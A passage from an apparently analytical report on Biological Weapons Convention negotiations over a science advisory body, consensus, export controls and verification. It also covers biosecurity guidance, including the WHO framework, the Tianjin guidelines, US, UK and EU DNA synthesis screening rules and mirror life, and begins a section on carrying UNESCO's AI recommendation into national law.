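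The review conference would choose broad themes. The annual meeting of states parties could assign specific topics within those themes, and states or the experts could suggest others. The Review Group would then write a general review, which the Reporting Committee would use to prepare a report with findings and recommendations. Both bodies would work by consensus but include minority views, which is a sensible way to avoid limiting the texts to points every member accepts.

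The cycle would take about a year. If states assigned a topic in December, the Review Group would normally meet by March and the Reporting Committee would then meet twice, in time to report to the following December's meeting. That is about as fast as the UN's AI panel and far faster than a review every five years.

For a narrower question, states could approve a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders, through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates agreed on 60 days' notice before such a group meets, but let its members shorten the notice period. An earlier proposal had provided for "emergency" meetings, which would have led to disagreement over what counts as an emergency. Shorter notice would help only once the group existed,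 since any state could still block its creation.

Experts would have to disclose any conflict of interest to the mechanism's chair, who would inform the other members and could ask the expert to stand aside. The draft doesn't require these disclosures to be published, and the experts would meet in private. The UN's AI panel has faced criticism for a similar arrangement. In August 2026 delegates asked what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict, and whether the nominating government would share the blame, but they didn't settle either question. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) adds, from personal experience on advisory committees, that experts take declarations seriously because they can lose later appointments and funding over a false one. This is probably true of academics who depend on their reputation, but less so of military scientists whose careers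 depend on one government.

Money could also affect who takes part. Under the draft, members' regular contributions would cover travel for the Reporting Committee but not for the Review Group, the body meant to include everyone. Poorer countries would need sponsors or have to join online. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU already supported the attendance of 33 experts from developing countries at the August session.

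The October draft was also unclear about staffing. One annex provided for three new posts at the support unit to serve both mechanisms and the unit's other work, while another provided for three for the science mechanism alone. In February 2026, delegates agreed on the main staffing paragraph by leaving the numbers blank.

A more basic weakness is that many negotiators have never used scientific advice. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes delegates who expect a question to lead directly to an answer, and the answer directly to a policy. In practice, the wording of a question shapes the answer, and experts may know something important that nobody asked about. Writing detailed rules for reports before anyone has read one could make this view harder to correct.

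### The chemical weapons board as a model

Much of this design resembles the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That board also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity for up to two three-year terms, and it can also draw on temporary working groups.

The main difference between the two advisory bodies is who runs them. The chemical treaty has a permanent organisation in The Hague, whose director-general appoints the board's members from lists that states submit, sets up temporary groups and passes the advice on to governments. States are consulted, but no single state can hold up an appointment. The BWC has no director-general, so the draft gives most of those decisions to states collectively. They would have to agree on the 25 names and the broad themes, and any one of them could block a temporary group.

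The chemical board also advises an organisation that can act on the advice itself, for instance by changing how its laboratories analyse samples. A BWC committee would send its findings to governments, and the support unit could do little beyond distributing them. Even very good advice would therefore take effect only if states later acted on it, which is one reason the verification talks matter as well as the science body.

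In February 2024, experts met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a scientific advisory body for the BWC, with AI as the subject. An exercise like this can test whether scientists from different countries can turn a broad topic into usable advice. It is a much weaker test of whether governments would approve the topic, the experts or the recommendations, the stages that have delayed the real body. Work on the design has continued alongside the negotiation. During the August 2026 session, UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, held two discussions with the support unit on how technology could support the Convention and what a lasting advisory mechanism might look like.

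### What 93.5 per cent means

The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, has tracked agreement on the text by colour. Green passages are formally agreed, yellow ones have been agreed only in informal consultations, and white ones are still open. Square brackets mark proposals that at least one delegation rejects.

| Date in 2026 | Share of the draft | Days left afterwards |
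|---|---|---|
| 11 February | About 70% green | 12 |
| 18 August, morning | 90.6% green | 9 |
| 21 August, afternoon | 93.1% green | 5 |
| 21 August, close | 93.5% green or yellow | 5 |

At the closing meeting, Meyer compared the negotiation to climbing the Himalaya, where the last steps are the problem. The pace of the August session supports his comparison. The green share rose by 2.5 percentage points in four working days, from Tuesday to Friday. At that pace, the remaining 6.9 points would take eleven days, and the group had five. But this projection is too pessimistic, because negotiators often save their concessions for the final night.

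The percentage of agreed text is misleading mainly because delegates accept each green paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If the document fails, no state has to stand by any part of it, so 93.5% agreement has the same legal result as 20%. India, which was helping to broker one of the compromises, reminded colleagues that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", according to a United Nations transcript.

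The count also measures words, and only a few of them are in dispute. Meyer had set aside some of the hardest subjects at the start of the session, so the share could rise without any discussion of them. After August, about six disputes remained: export restrictions, the cooperation fund, parts of the science mechanism, verification, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting. If each had an independent 90% chance of being settled, the chance of settling all six would be only 53%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. In practice the chances are linked, because a state may concede on one subject in return for another, or hold one back to gain leverage over the rest.

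Russia did this openly on 18 August. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* shows Russia's delegate declining to turn several yellow passages green, including one on a list of ten reserve experts, until other delegations accepted a yellow paragraph in a different annex. He did not object to the reserve list itself. His complaint had some basis, since other states were then delaying text they had accepted informally. Meyer had asked on the first day why countries sent delegates to informal consultations if they wouldn't stand by the results.

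From Wednesday the chair divided the work among small groups that met at the same time. These groups produced most of the week's compromises, but many delegations have only one person available. On the last afternoon, Australia's representative said she was seeing one text for the first time because a small delegation could not attend every meeting. Australia accepted the text less than an hour later, but a country whose government takes longer to send instructions might not have.

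### Consensus and the annual meeting

Russia wants the words "by consensus" written into the rules for the new science body, which would protect any state that expects to be outnumbered. Russia has reason to expect this. CBW Events identifies Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction. The two countries' ministers met a week before the August session and announced closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC.

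Opponents of the consensus wording argue that the working group shouldn't dictate how a review conference takes decisions. On the last day of the August session, Germany asked for square brackets around the wording in one paragraph on the science body. The review conference already works by consensus in practice, so deleting the wording there would change little at first. Deleting it would matter more for the expert bodies, where a consensus rule could let one government's nominee hold up a finding, although the provision for minority views would limit the damage.

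States also disagree about how often the experts should report. Russia wanted their advice to go to the review conference, held every five years, and opposed a US proposal to send it each year to the meeting of states parties, whose powers were also in dispute. Iran wanted all findings to pass through the Review Group, where every member state can have an expert. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". France and Germany also favoured more frequent reporting.

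Pakistan brokered a compromise the next day. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. This gave Britain the timely reports it wanted and allowed Russia and Iran to keep the smaller committee from reporting directly to governments.

The United States also stands alone in opposing any reference to geographical or gender balance in the choice of experts. Niger wanted a membership that actually reflected "equitable geographical representation", and speakers from Africa, Asia and Latin America supported this. Uganda's delegate said that his country has many outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts discussed them without people from places like his. Russia and Iran accepted the geographical wording but preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women to "gender balance". The US delegate answered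 "regrettably, we cannot" when the chair asked the United States to join the consensus.

### Export restrictions

The dispute over sanctions and export licences is older than the working group and probably the hardest to settle. Iran, Cuba and Belarus want the text to address unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for economic and trade sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them equipment or materials. Exporting countries want to keep the final decision on sales, since they would be blamed if a fermenter they had sold ended up in a weapons programme.

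On 21 August, delegations argued over one clause in a paragraph drafted by India and Norway. The paragraph asked states to make their rules on international transfers consistent with the Convention, "including inter alia Article X". The United States objected that naming Article X without Articles III or VII created an imbalance, and Germany, Japan and South Korea also disliked the reference. Iran replied that naming Article X was appropriate because the section was about cooperation under that article. Belarus added that "inter alia" left the other articles with equal legal standing.

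Belarus seems legally right, and the phrase would change no state's obligations. But a country refused a licence could later quote the paragraph as evidence that members expect exporters to give particular weight to cooperation, so a government that expects to refuse licences has a reason to resist the phrase.

The same group of states also agreed that day to recall earlier understandings on restrictions and to urge members not to hamper one another's economic or technological development. But in the afternoon they stalled over whether a body overseeing cooperation "may", "should" or "will" write a factual report. The United States wanted "may" and Iran wanted "will", according to the United Nations transcript of the final meeting.

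### Money for cooperation

India recalled that developing countries had first asked for a cooperation fund that all members would have to pay into, and had accepted voluntary contributions as a concession. The discussion then turned to who would be allowed to contribute.

The United States objected to language allowing funding from anyone other than states parties. At one August meeting, every other speaker on the subject wanted a wider range of contributors. The Netherlands was the most blunt, saying it was unlikely to contribute if the EU couldn't. CBW Events said the US reasons were unclear but seemed to indicate a change in national policy.

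A fund open to companies and foundations could give them influence over its projects. Under the October draft, a private donor that gave at least 20% of the fund's target could speak as an observer in the steering group. India suggested moving such donors to the larger advisory group, keeping them out of the first discussion of projects. The consultations, led by Canada and South Africa, had not produced an agreement by the end of the session.

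### Verification and the US proposal to use AI

The draft would create another working group, open to all members, to develop possible measures such as mandatory declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected breaches. That group would report to the review conference after next, in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Even if all goes well, binding verification is therefore likely to be more than five years away.

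The United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures, although members had already accepted the phrase in the 2022 mandate. India wanted any system to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". The Netherlands resolved part of the dispute by borrowing the structure of the treaty's Article I, so that the new group could discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. Delegates accepted this on 21 August, since none could easily object to the wording of a ban they had already joined.

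President Trump announced a more ambitious US initiative in his General Assembly speech of September 2025, promising an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Software could help by comparing states' declarations with scientific papers, purchases, shipping records and satellite images, and picking out sites where they don't match.

Identifying suspicious sites is much easier than proving a violation. Suppose a system examined 10,000 laboratories, ten of which were doing prohibited work, and classified 99% of each group correctly. It would flag nearly all ten, but also about 100 innocent laboratories. Someone would have to visit them all to tell which were which, and the BWC has no inspectors. The system would also have little data to use, because many states file incomplete forms or none. Other governments would want to know who trained the system and whether its owner could alter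 the results.

The US idea of AI-assisted verification had little visible effect on the negotiation. The chair's draft of 1 October 2025, issued a week after the speech, does not mention AI by name. CBW Events' daily reports from August 2026 record US positions on legally binding measures, donors and the selection of experts, but no proposal for AI-assisted verification. If members create the new group, the idea would fit its remit, which includes technologies that could make new verification measures possible. It would then have to compete with declarations and visits, even though it depends on them to work.

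### The last session and the 2027 review conference

The working group's tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. In a video address on the first day, Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and asked states to "give these new mechanisms the people and resources they need", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The session is in the Tempus Building, a temporary structure at the UN's Geneva site, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. CBW Events thought August's parallel groups were more effective in the small meeting rooms beneath the Assembly Hall than they would have been in the Tempus Building.

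The meeting of states parties follows on 14–16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. An agreed report would go to that conference, which would still have to adopt it by consensus and then make the decisions that the working group left open:

- whether to establish the two mechanisms together, and with how many staff
- which 25 experts sit on the Reporting Committee, and which themes they study first
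- how large a cooperation fund to aim for
- whether to open new talks on verification, and for how many days a year

In the version that delegates discussed in February, the mechanism's chair would compile the list of experts for the conference to approve, but the mechanism would have no chair until the conference had created it. CBW Events saw a strong case for a one-off arrangement the first time. Without one, members could approve the mechanism in 2027 but have to wait until a later meeting to approve its experts. Meyer had a similar delay in mind when he told delegates in August that the 2027 conference might need to put some decisions into effect immediately.

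If the group fails to agree, the review conference could take up the same text, but the same states could block it there. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" and that members would not repeat the work. CBW Events also doubts that many states would pay for another four years of talks.

Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons, so its members could arrange scientific advice for investigating alleged attacks. They would not have to balance two mechanisms, because the Protocol has no counterpart to the Convention's Article X. But countries that have spent four years negotiating for the cooperation fund would have little reason to move to the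 new forum.

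## Writing biosecurity guidance that laboratories and DNA suppliers follow

While members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiate, laboratories order DNA and grow pathogens under rules from other sources, including governments, funders, the World Health Organization (WHO), academies of science and the companies that make DNA to order. Many of these rules began as voluntary guidance, and some have become conditions for receiving public money.

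### What resolution 1540 already requires

Every government already has some binding duties in this area under Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004. States must refuse support to non-state groups that seek biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use these weapons. The laws must also cover accomplices and financiers. States must control the materials involved through secure storage, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

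The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" laws but leaves each state to decide which laws qualify. It doesn't mention made-to-order DNA, which was a small business in 2004. A government can reasonably argue that the DNA of a dangerous pathogen counts among the "related materials" that states must control, because that term covers items on international and national control lists, but another government could read the same words and do nothing about DNA suppliers. The committee that tracks implementation can ask questions and arrange help, but it can't penalise a state for weak laws.

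Voluntary guidance can therefore help a ministry that takes the duty seriously by describing what it still needs to know, which is what adequate control looks like in a laboratory or a company's order department.

### The World Health Organization's framework

WHO began by consulting experts in four working groups and summarised their discussions in May 2022 in *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences*. It published the finished text, *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, that September. The framework sets out values, principles, tools and mechanisms that governments and others can use to reduce biological risks and oversee dual-use research.

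The framework joins three kinds of work that many countries leave to separate offices. Biosafety protects people from laboratory accidents, laboratory biosecurity protects the laboratory's materials from theft and misuse, and the third kind is oversight of research whose results could themselves cause harm. Securing materials does not stop someone from publishing a dangerous method in a journal, and a country with good biosafety rules can still have no one responsible for overseeing such research.

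WHO wrote the framework as a starting point for national rules, not as a model law. This approach suits an organisation whose members range from countries with hundreds of high-security laboratories to countries with none. It also makes adoption hard to count, because states don't sign the framework and a ministry can use parts of it without reporting that it has. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* describes one visible case, a WHO pilot in Uganda. The pilot is evidence that officials in one country worked through the text with WHO's help, but only a new law, budget line or review committee would show that the work lasted.

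WHO later set up a technical advisory group on the subject, and it has continued to publish advice on using the framework. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that many researchers may not recognise when their work could be misused. Guidance that relies on scientists to report their own risky projects can therefore fail without anyone breaking a rule. A funder can partly solve this by asking about misuse in the grant application, so that every applicant has to answer and a second person reads the answer. But this adds paperwork for the great majority of projects, which pose no such risk.

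### What the US withdrawal from WHO changed

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country had been responsible for 22% of members' compulsory contributions and had also given large voluntary sums. In May 2025 the other members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed.

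The withdrawal has little direct effect on American laboratories, because the framework never bound them and they must follow their own government's rules. WHO also continued the work, publishing its questions and answers two weeks after the US departure. The loss is probably greater in countries that rely on WHO's staff to turn a general framework into local procedures. A pilot like Uganda's takes months of work, and an organisation short of money can postpone one without announcing it.

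The United States has also lost its vote on what WHO does next. American scientists outside government can still advise WHO as individuals, but they can't commit any US agency to following the resulting guidance.

### Who wrote the Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines address scientists more directly. Scholars at Tianjin University first wrote them as a model code of conduct, which China and Pakistan submitted to the 2016 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. The InterAcademy Partnership (2022), a worldwide network of science academies, says it then revised the code with Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a US research centre. The three organisations worked in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

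The State Department also supported the American side of the project, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. Two online workshops in spring 2021 drew just over 20 participants from 15 countries. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the text on 7 July (*Certificate of Endorsement*, 2021). In September, China sent it to the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021) attributes the text to discussions among scientists from 21 countries.

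The InterAcademy Partnership's *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* set out ten principles, which cover ethical standards, compliance with the law, responsible conduct of research, respect for research participants, management of the research process, education, sharing findings, public engagement, the role of institutions and international cooperation. Few scientists would object to any of them. The guidelines encourage scientists, institutions and governments to build "elements" of the principles into their own practices, protocols and regulations, so a university can adopt only three of the ten and still be doing what the guidelines recommend.

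This flexibility helped the text gain support but makes that support hard to interpret. Supporters often mention that the InterAcademy Partnership has more than 140 member academies, but the six people who signed the certificate were the network's own officers. Their signatures don't show that the member academies adopted the guidelines, and an academy's adoption wouldn't show that any laboratory had changed its training. Better evidence would be a count of universities that have rewritten their codes since 2021, with the old and new wording side by side.

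### The dispute over one sentence

The guidelines' supporters also wanted recognition from the Biological Weapons Convention's members. CBW Events describes how delegates meeting on 17 August 2026 debated a sentence about the guidelines in the working group's draft report. An earlier version said the group would "endorse" the guidelines, but by August the verb was "acknowledge". Iran proposed "take note". The United States wanted to delete the sentence, which Russia opposed. China replied that "acknowledge" was as far as it would go.

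| Proposal | Who wanted it | What it would have committed states to |
|---|---|---|
| "Endorse" | Earlier draft | Approval of the content, which others could later quote as an agreed expectation |
| "Acknowledge" | China, as its minimum | Recognition that the guidelines exist and are relevant, without approval of each principle |
| "Take note" | Iran | No position for or against |
| Deletion | United States | Nothing, though anyone could still use the guidelines |

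None of the verbs would have created a legal duty. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. "Acknowledge" has no such fixed meaning, and negotiators often choose it for that reason. Supporters can present it as mild praise, while critics can say that they only admitted the document existed.

The difference matters most to an official who wants to use the guidelines in their own country. If the Convention's members had endorsed them, the official could tell a sceptical minister that the country had already approved the content. If members only agreed to "take note" of them, the official would have to argue for the principles on their merits. A university that likes the guidelines can adopt them under any of the four outcomes.

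The United States wanted to delete a reference to the guidelines even though its State Department had helped to pay for them. CBW Events records no reason. The text had not become more demanding since 2021, so the United States probably objected to its sponsor or to the use of UN documents to promote it. The guidelines are named after a Chinese city. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that a senior Chinese diplomat had presented them in Geneva during tension with Washington over the origins of Covid-19.

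The working group could avoid the problem by encouraging codes of conduct in general and describing what a good one contains, without naming any. This would not disadvantage laboratories, but it would deny China the credit. Under the consensus rule, China can insist on keeping the name, just as the United States can insist on deleting it. CBW Events reported no settlement by the end of the August session. Sponsors of a voluntary text may do better to seek a neutral name at the start, before governments associate the text with one side.

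### How DNA suppliers began to screen orders

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA have gone much further than codes of conduct. DNA synthesis screening consists of two checks. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and it verifies that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible use for the order. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers need such material too. A trained employee therefore has to review the match, ask questions if necessary and decide whether to fill the order, refuse it or inform the authorities.

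Companies began screening DNA orders before governments issued guidance for them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed consortia to acquire or develop their own. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains that industry leaders founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 because no government guidance addressed DNA suppliers. Members follow a common protocol, updated in 2017, for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and alerting authorities.

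The US government issued its first guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. It could draw on methods that companies were already using, which made the guidance realistic but limited it to what the industry had found affordable.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, a voluntary standard that sets requirements for producing synthetic genes and checking their quality, and includes screening. Outside auditors can assess a company against the standard, and buyers can write it into contracts. A supplier in a country without rules can use it to show foreign customers that it takes precautions. ISO doesn't certify companies itself, so a careful buyer still has to ask who carried out the audit.

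Smaller suppliers also need affordable tools. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that grew out of work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presents it as a transparent baseline that many kinds of supplier can use, but concludes that suppliers need further incentives, particularly outside the United States. Even with free software, a supplier still has to pay an employee to review the matches, and it may lose customers who dislike the questions.

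### The US rule of November 2026

The US government funds a large share of the country's biological research, so it can set conditions on where grant recipients buy DNA without passing a law. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), said that funding agencies were to require researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders.

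The requirement's first stage was due on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that this was 15 months late. In the meantime, suppliers had a framework that the government had promised to change, and they could not know what the new one would require.

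The new policy is much stricter. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders through a service verified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified service hasn't authorised.

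The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that NIST will now set the standards and verify the screening services, while the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers. NIST will also run realistic tests to see whether suppliers and screening services catch what they should, which will let US officials compare a supplier's claims with its results for the first time.

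Penalties fall on researchers and their institutions. An institution can lose its funding immediately for a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's purchase can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have strong reasons to control purchasing centrally, even if their scientists find that slower.

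Outside experts mostly favoured the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that the policy would make misuse harder but give biosafety officers a lot of extra work. Gigi Gronvall, who led the Johns Hopkins team on the Tianjin guidelines, called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

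NIST may be the policy's weak point. It has to write standards, verify services and organise tests before the policy takes full effect in October 2027, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money was certain. If NIST verifies only a few services by then, the government would have to either delay the rule or leave researchers with too few suppliers. The number of verified services in mid-2027 will be an early sign of whether the timetable is realistic.

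### Who the US policy leaves out

The policy depends on federal money, so it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many of those laboratories will still buy from suppliers that screen every customer, because running two systems is inconvenient for suppliers. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

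Some large US suppliers therefore want a law that covers the whole market. Their support is partly self-interested, since they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts industry support among the reasons for the issue's political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules in their own favour. Publicly available screening tools and open test criteria would reduce that risk.

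In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Bipartisan bills are before the Senate and the House of Representatives. If Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for such a law, wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the new Congress. A statute would be harder for a later president to undo than the present policy, which the White House can revise on its own.

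### Britain and the European Union

*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which the government issued in 2024, aims to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate research. Its main advantage is that it addresses buyers as well as sellers, so a laboratory can learn in advance what a supplier will ask. The guidance was voluntary when issued, so a supplier could decline to follow it without penalty, though it might lose a few careful customers.

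The European Union has no binding rule yet, but the European Commission proposed one, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. According to *EU Biotech Act*, by the law firm White & Case, its biosecurity provisions would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, and create an advisory group to monitor new risks, including those from AI models in biology. The Commission's case was partly commercial, because suppliers that sell across Europe face different national rules in some countries and none in others.

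Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement in June, but it covers only the package's companion directive. *Bridging the gap*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this directive concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. The screening duties are in the main regulation, which the EU's institutions had not fully begun to negotiate around that time.

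| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | National policy of November 2026 | Government guidance of 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act |
| Legal force | Condition of federal life-science funding | Voluntary when issued | None until adopted |
| Whom it addresses | Funded researchers, and through them their suppliers | Suppliers and users | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and machines |
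| Main gap | Privately funded buyers | No penalty for ignoring it | No duty yet across the EU |

The US policy may have effects abroad before the European one exists. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to get access to the US market. A German company that wants to sell to American universities would have to qualify, and it would probably use the same system for its European orders. The argument is weaker for suppliers that sell only in their own region.

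### How many suppliers screen

IBBIS's map of DNA suppliers offers the best available view of worldwide uptake. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that the map lists more than 700 suppliers, of which only a small fraction have screening that can be identified from public information. Others may screen without advertising it, so the map gives only a minimum for how many do. The paper's four authors include people from IBBIS and from SecureDNA, which provides screening software, and both organisations want more companies to screen.

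The count also gives a five-person workshop the same weight as a multinational. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Both figures could be right, because a few large companies fill most of the orders. An adviser who wants to show success will prefer to cite the share of capacity. But small companies also matter for security, because a single order could lead to harm.

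Zakaria and colleagues find that many suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen, usually because their governments haven't considered the subject rather than because anyone opposes it. This is more hopeful than the situation in Geneva, where governments understand the proposals well and object to them. A ministry that has never dealt with synthetic DNA could start with the ISO standard and the free software, and cite resolution 1540 as its reason for acting.

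*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The first goal would mean more than 560 of the 700 companies on the IBBIS map. Sentinel Bio also wants legitimate customers to keep cheap and easy access, which matters because researchers who face long delays will press their governments to relax the rules.

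Monrad and colleagues' remaining goal is for policies and disclosures to preserve some uncertainty about individual suppliers, so that public information doesn't help someone with bad intentions. This limits what anyone can publish about the other goals. Researchers who study uptake, however, would like a full list of suppliers with test results. A regulator could publish totals each year and show the detailed results only to the companies concerned and to officials. The public would then know whether the system was improving but would have to trust the regulator about the details.

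### Mirror life

In late 2024 a group of scientists asked their own field not to create mirror life. Most biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. The amino acids in natural proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. In mirror organisms, these forms would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and the scientists expected that it would take at least another decade.

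*Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* by 38 scientists led by the biologist Katarzyna Adamala, warns that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it. The article recommends that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. It does not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could become useful drugs. Critics worry that a ban on a distant goal could discourage work on these molecules, because regulators may not distinguish them from mirror bacteria as carefully as the scientists did.

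UN bodies then took up the issue. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, and the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has issued a brief on the risks. Neither body can stop an experiment, and the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 are aimed at weapons, so they don't cover a university team that builds a mirror cell out of curiosity.

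At least one researcher, Adamala, gave up her work towards a mirror cell. She did so after discussing the danger with colleagues and before the UN bodies addressed the issue, so the credit belongs to the scientists. It is harder to tell whether funders have changed their behaviour, because a funder that receives no applications for such work has none to refuse. A written exclusion in its grant conditions would be clear evidence. The UN texts may matter most in countries whose scientists were not among the 38, where a funding agency could copy UNESCO's recommendation into its rules without having to judge the biology.

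## Carrying AI recommendations into national policy and law

To adopt advice on AI, officials compare their own laws and institutions with it, borrow a definition or a principle, make an agency responsible, fund the work and later report to other countries. Adding a condition to a funder's grants is not enough, because the advice concerns courts, schools, hospitals and police forces.

| Step | What an international body can do | What only the government can do | Public sign that it happened |
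|---|---|---|---|
| Assess its own rules | Supply a questionnaire, experts and money | Open its files and admit gaps | A published assessment |
| Borrow definitions or principles | Offer exact wording, with notes on what it means | Put the wording into a policy or law | Matching text |
| Assign an agency | Describe how other countries have done it | Give an agency powers | A decree or statute naming the agency |
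| Fund the work | Pay for a first study or some training | Pay salaries every year | A budget line |
| Report back | Provide a common format and a place to publish | Disclose what didn't work | A dated report that others can check |

Governments can stop after any step. Stopping after the second is tempting because adopting new wording costs very little, while the later steps need funding every year.

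An international body helps most when a country starts turning AI recommendations into policy. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has an online toolkit that officials can use to map their AI policies and look up examples from elsewhere, according to the site hosting OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* (2026). When the country later reports on its policies, an international body can do little more than keep the records. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) is an entry in the organization's public database of AI policies. Cambodia's national contact point added the entry in May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it in July.

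Such databases favour governments that publish a lot. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), which uses a similar database, acknowledges that differences in transparency between countries may create gaps and biases. A missing entry can mean a government has done nothing, or only that nobody uploaded the document.

### What UNESCO asked of governments

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The United States, which rejoined in 2023, never voted on it, so the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* is slightly inaccurate in describing it as the only text that all 194 member states have adopted.

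UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out values, principles and eleven policy areas, including data and health. Under the Recommendation, governments should set up a procedure for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, particularly those that public authorities use. They should investigate harms and provide redress. They should refuse to give AI systems legal personality, so that a person or an organisation always remains responsible.

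States apply UNESCO's recommendation "on a voluntary basis", so ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) overstates its force in saying that it "commits" all members to its principles. Members do have firmer procedural duties under UNESCO's constitution, which requires them to put each recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it.

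The Recommendation offers no single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology, and instead describes the relevant features of AI systems at length. This is reasonable in a text on ethics, but someone drafting a law needs a definition that companies can use to determine whether the law covers their products. The Recommendation leaves a similar gap on safety, where it calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" but leaves others to write them.

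### The readiness assessment

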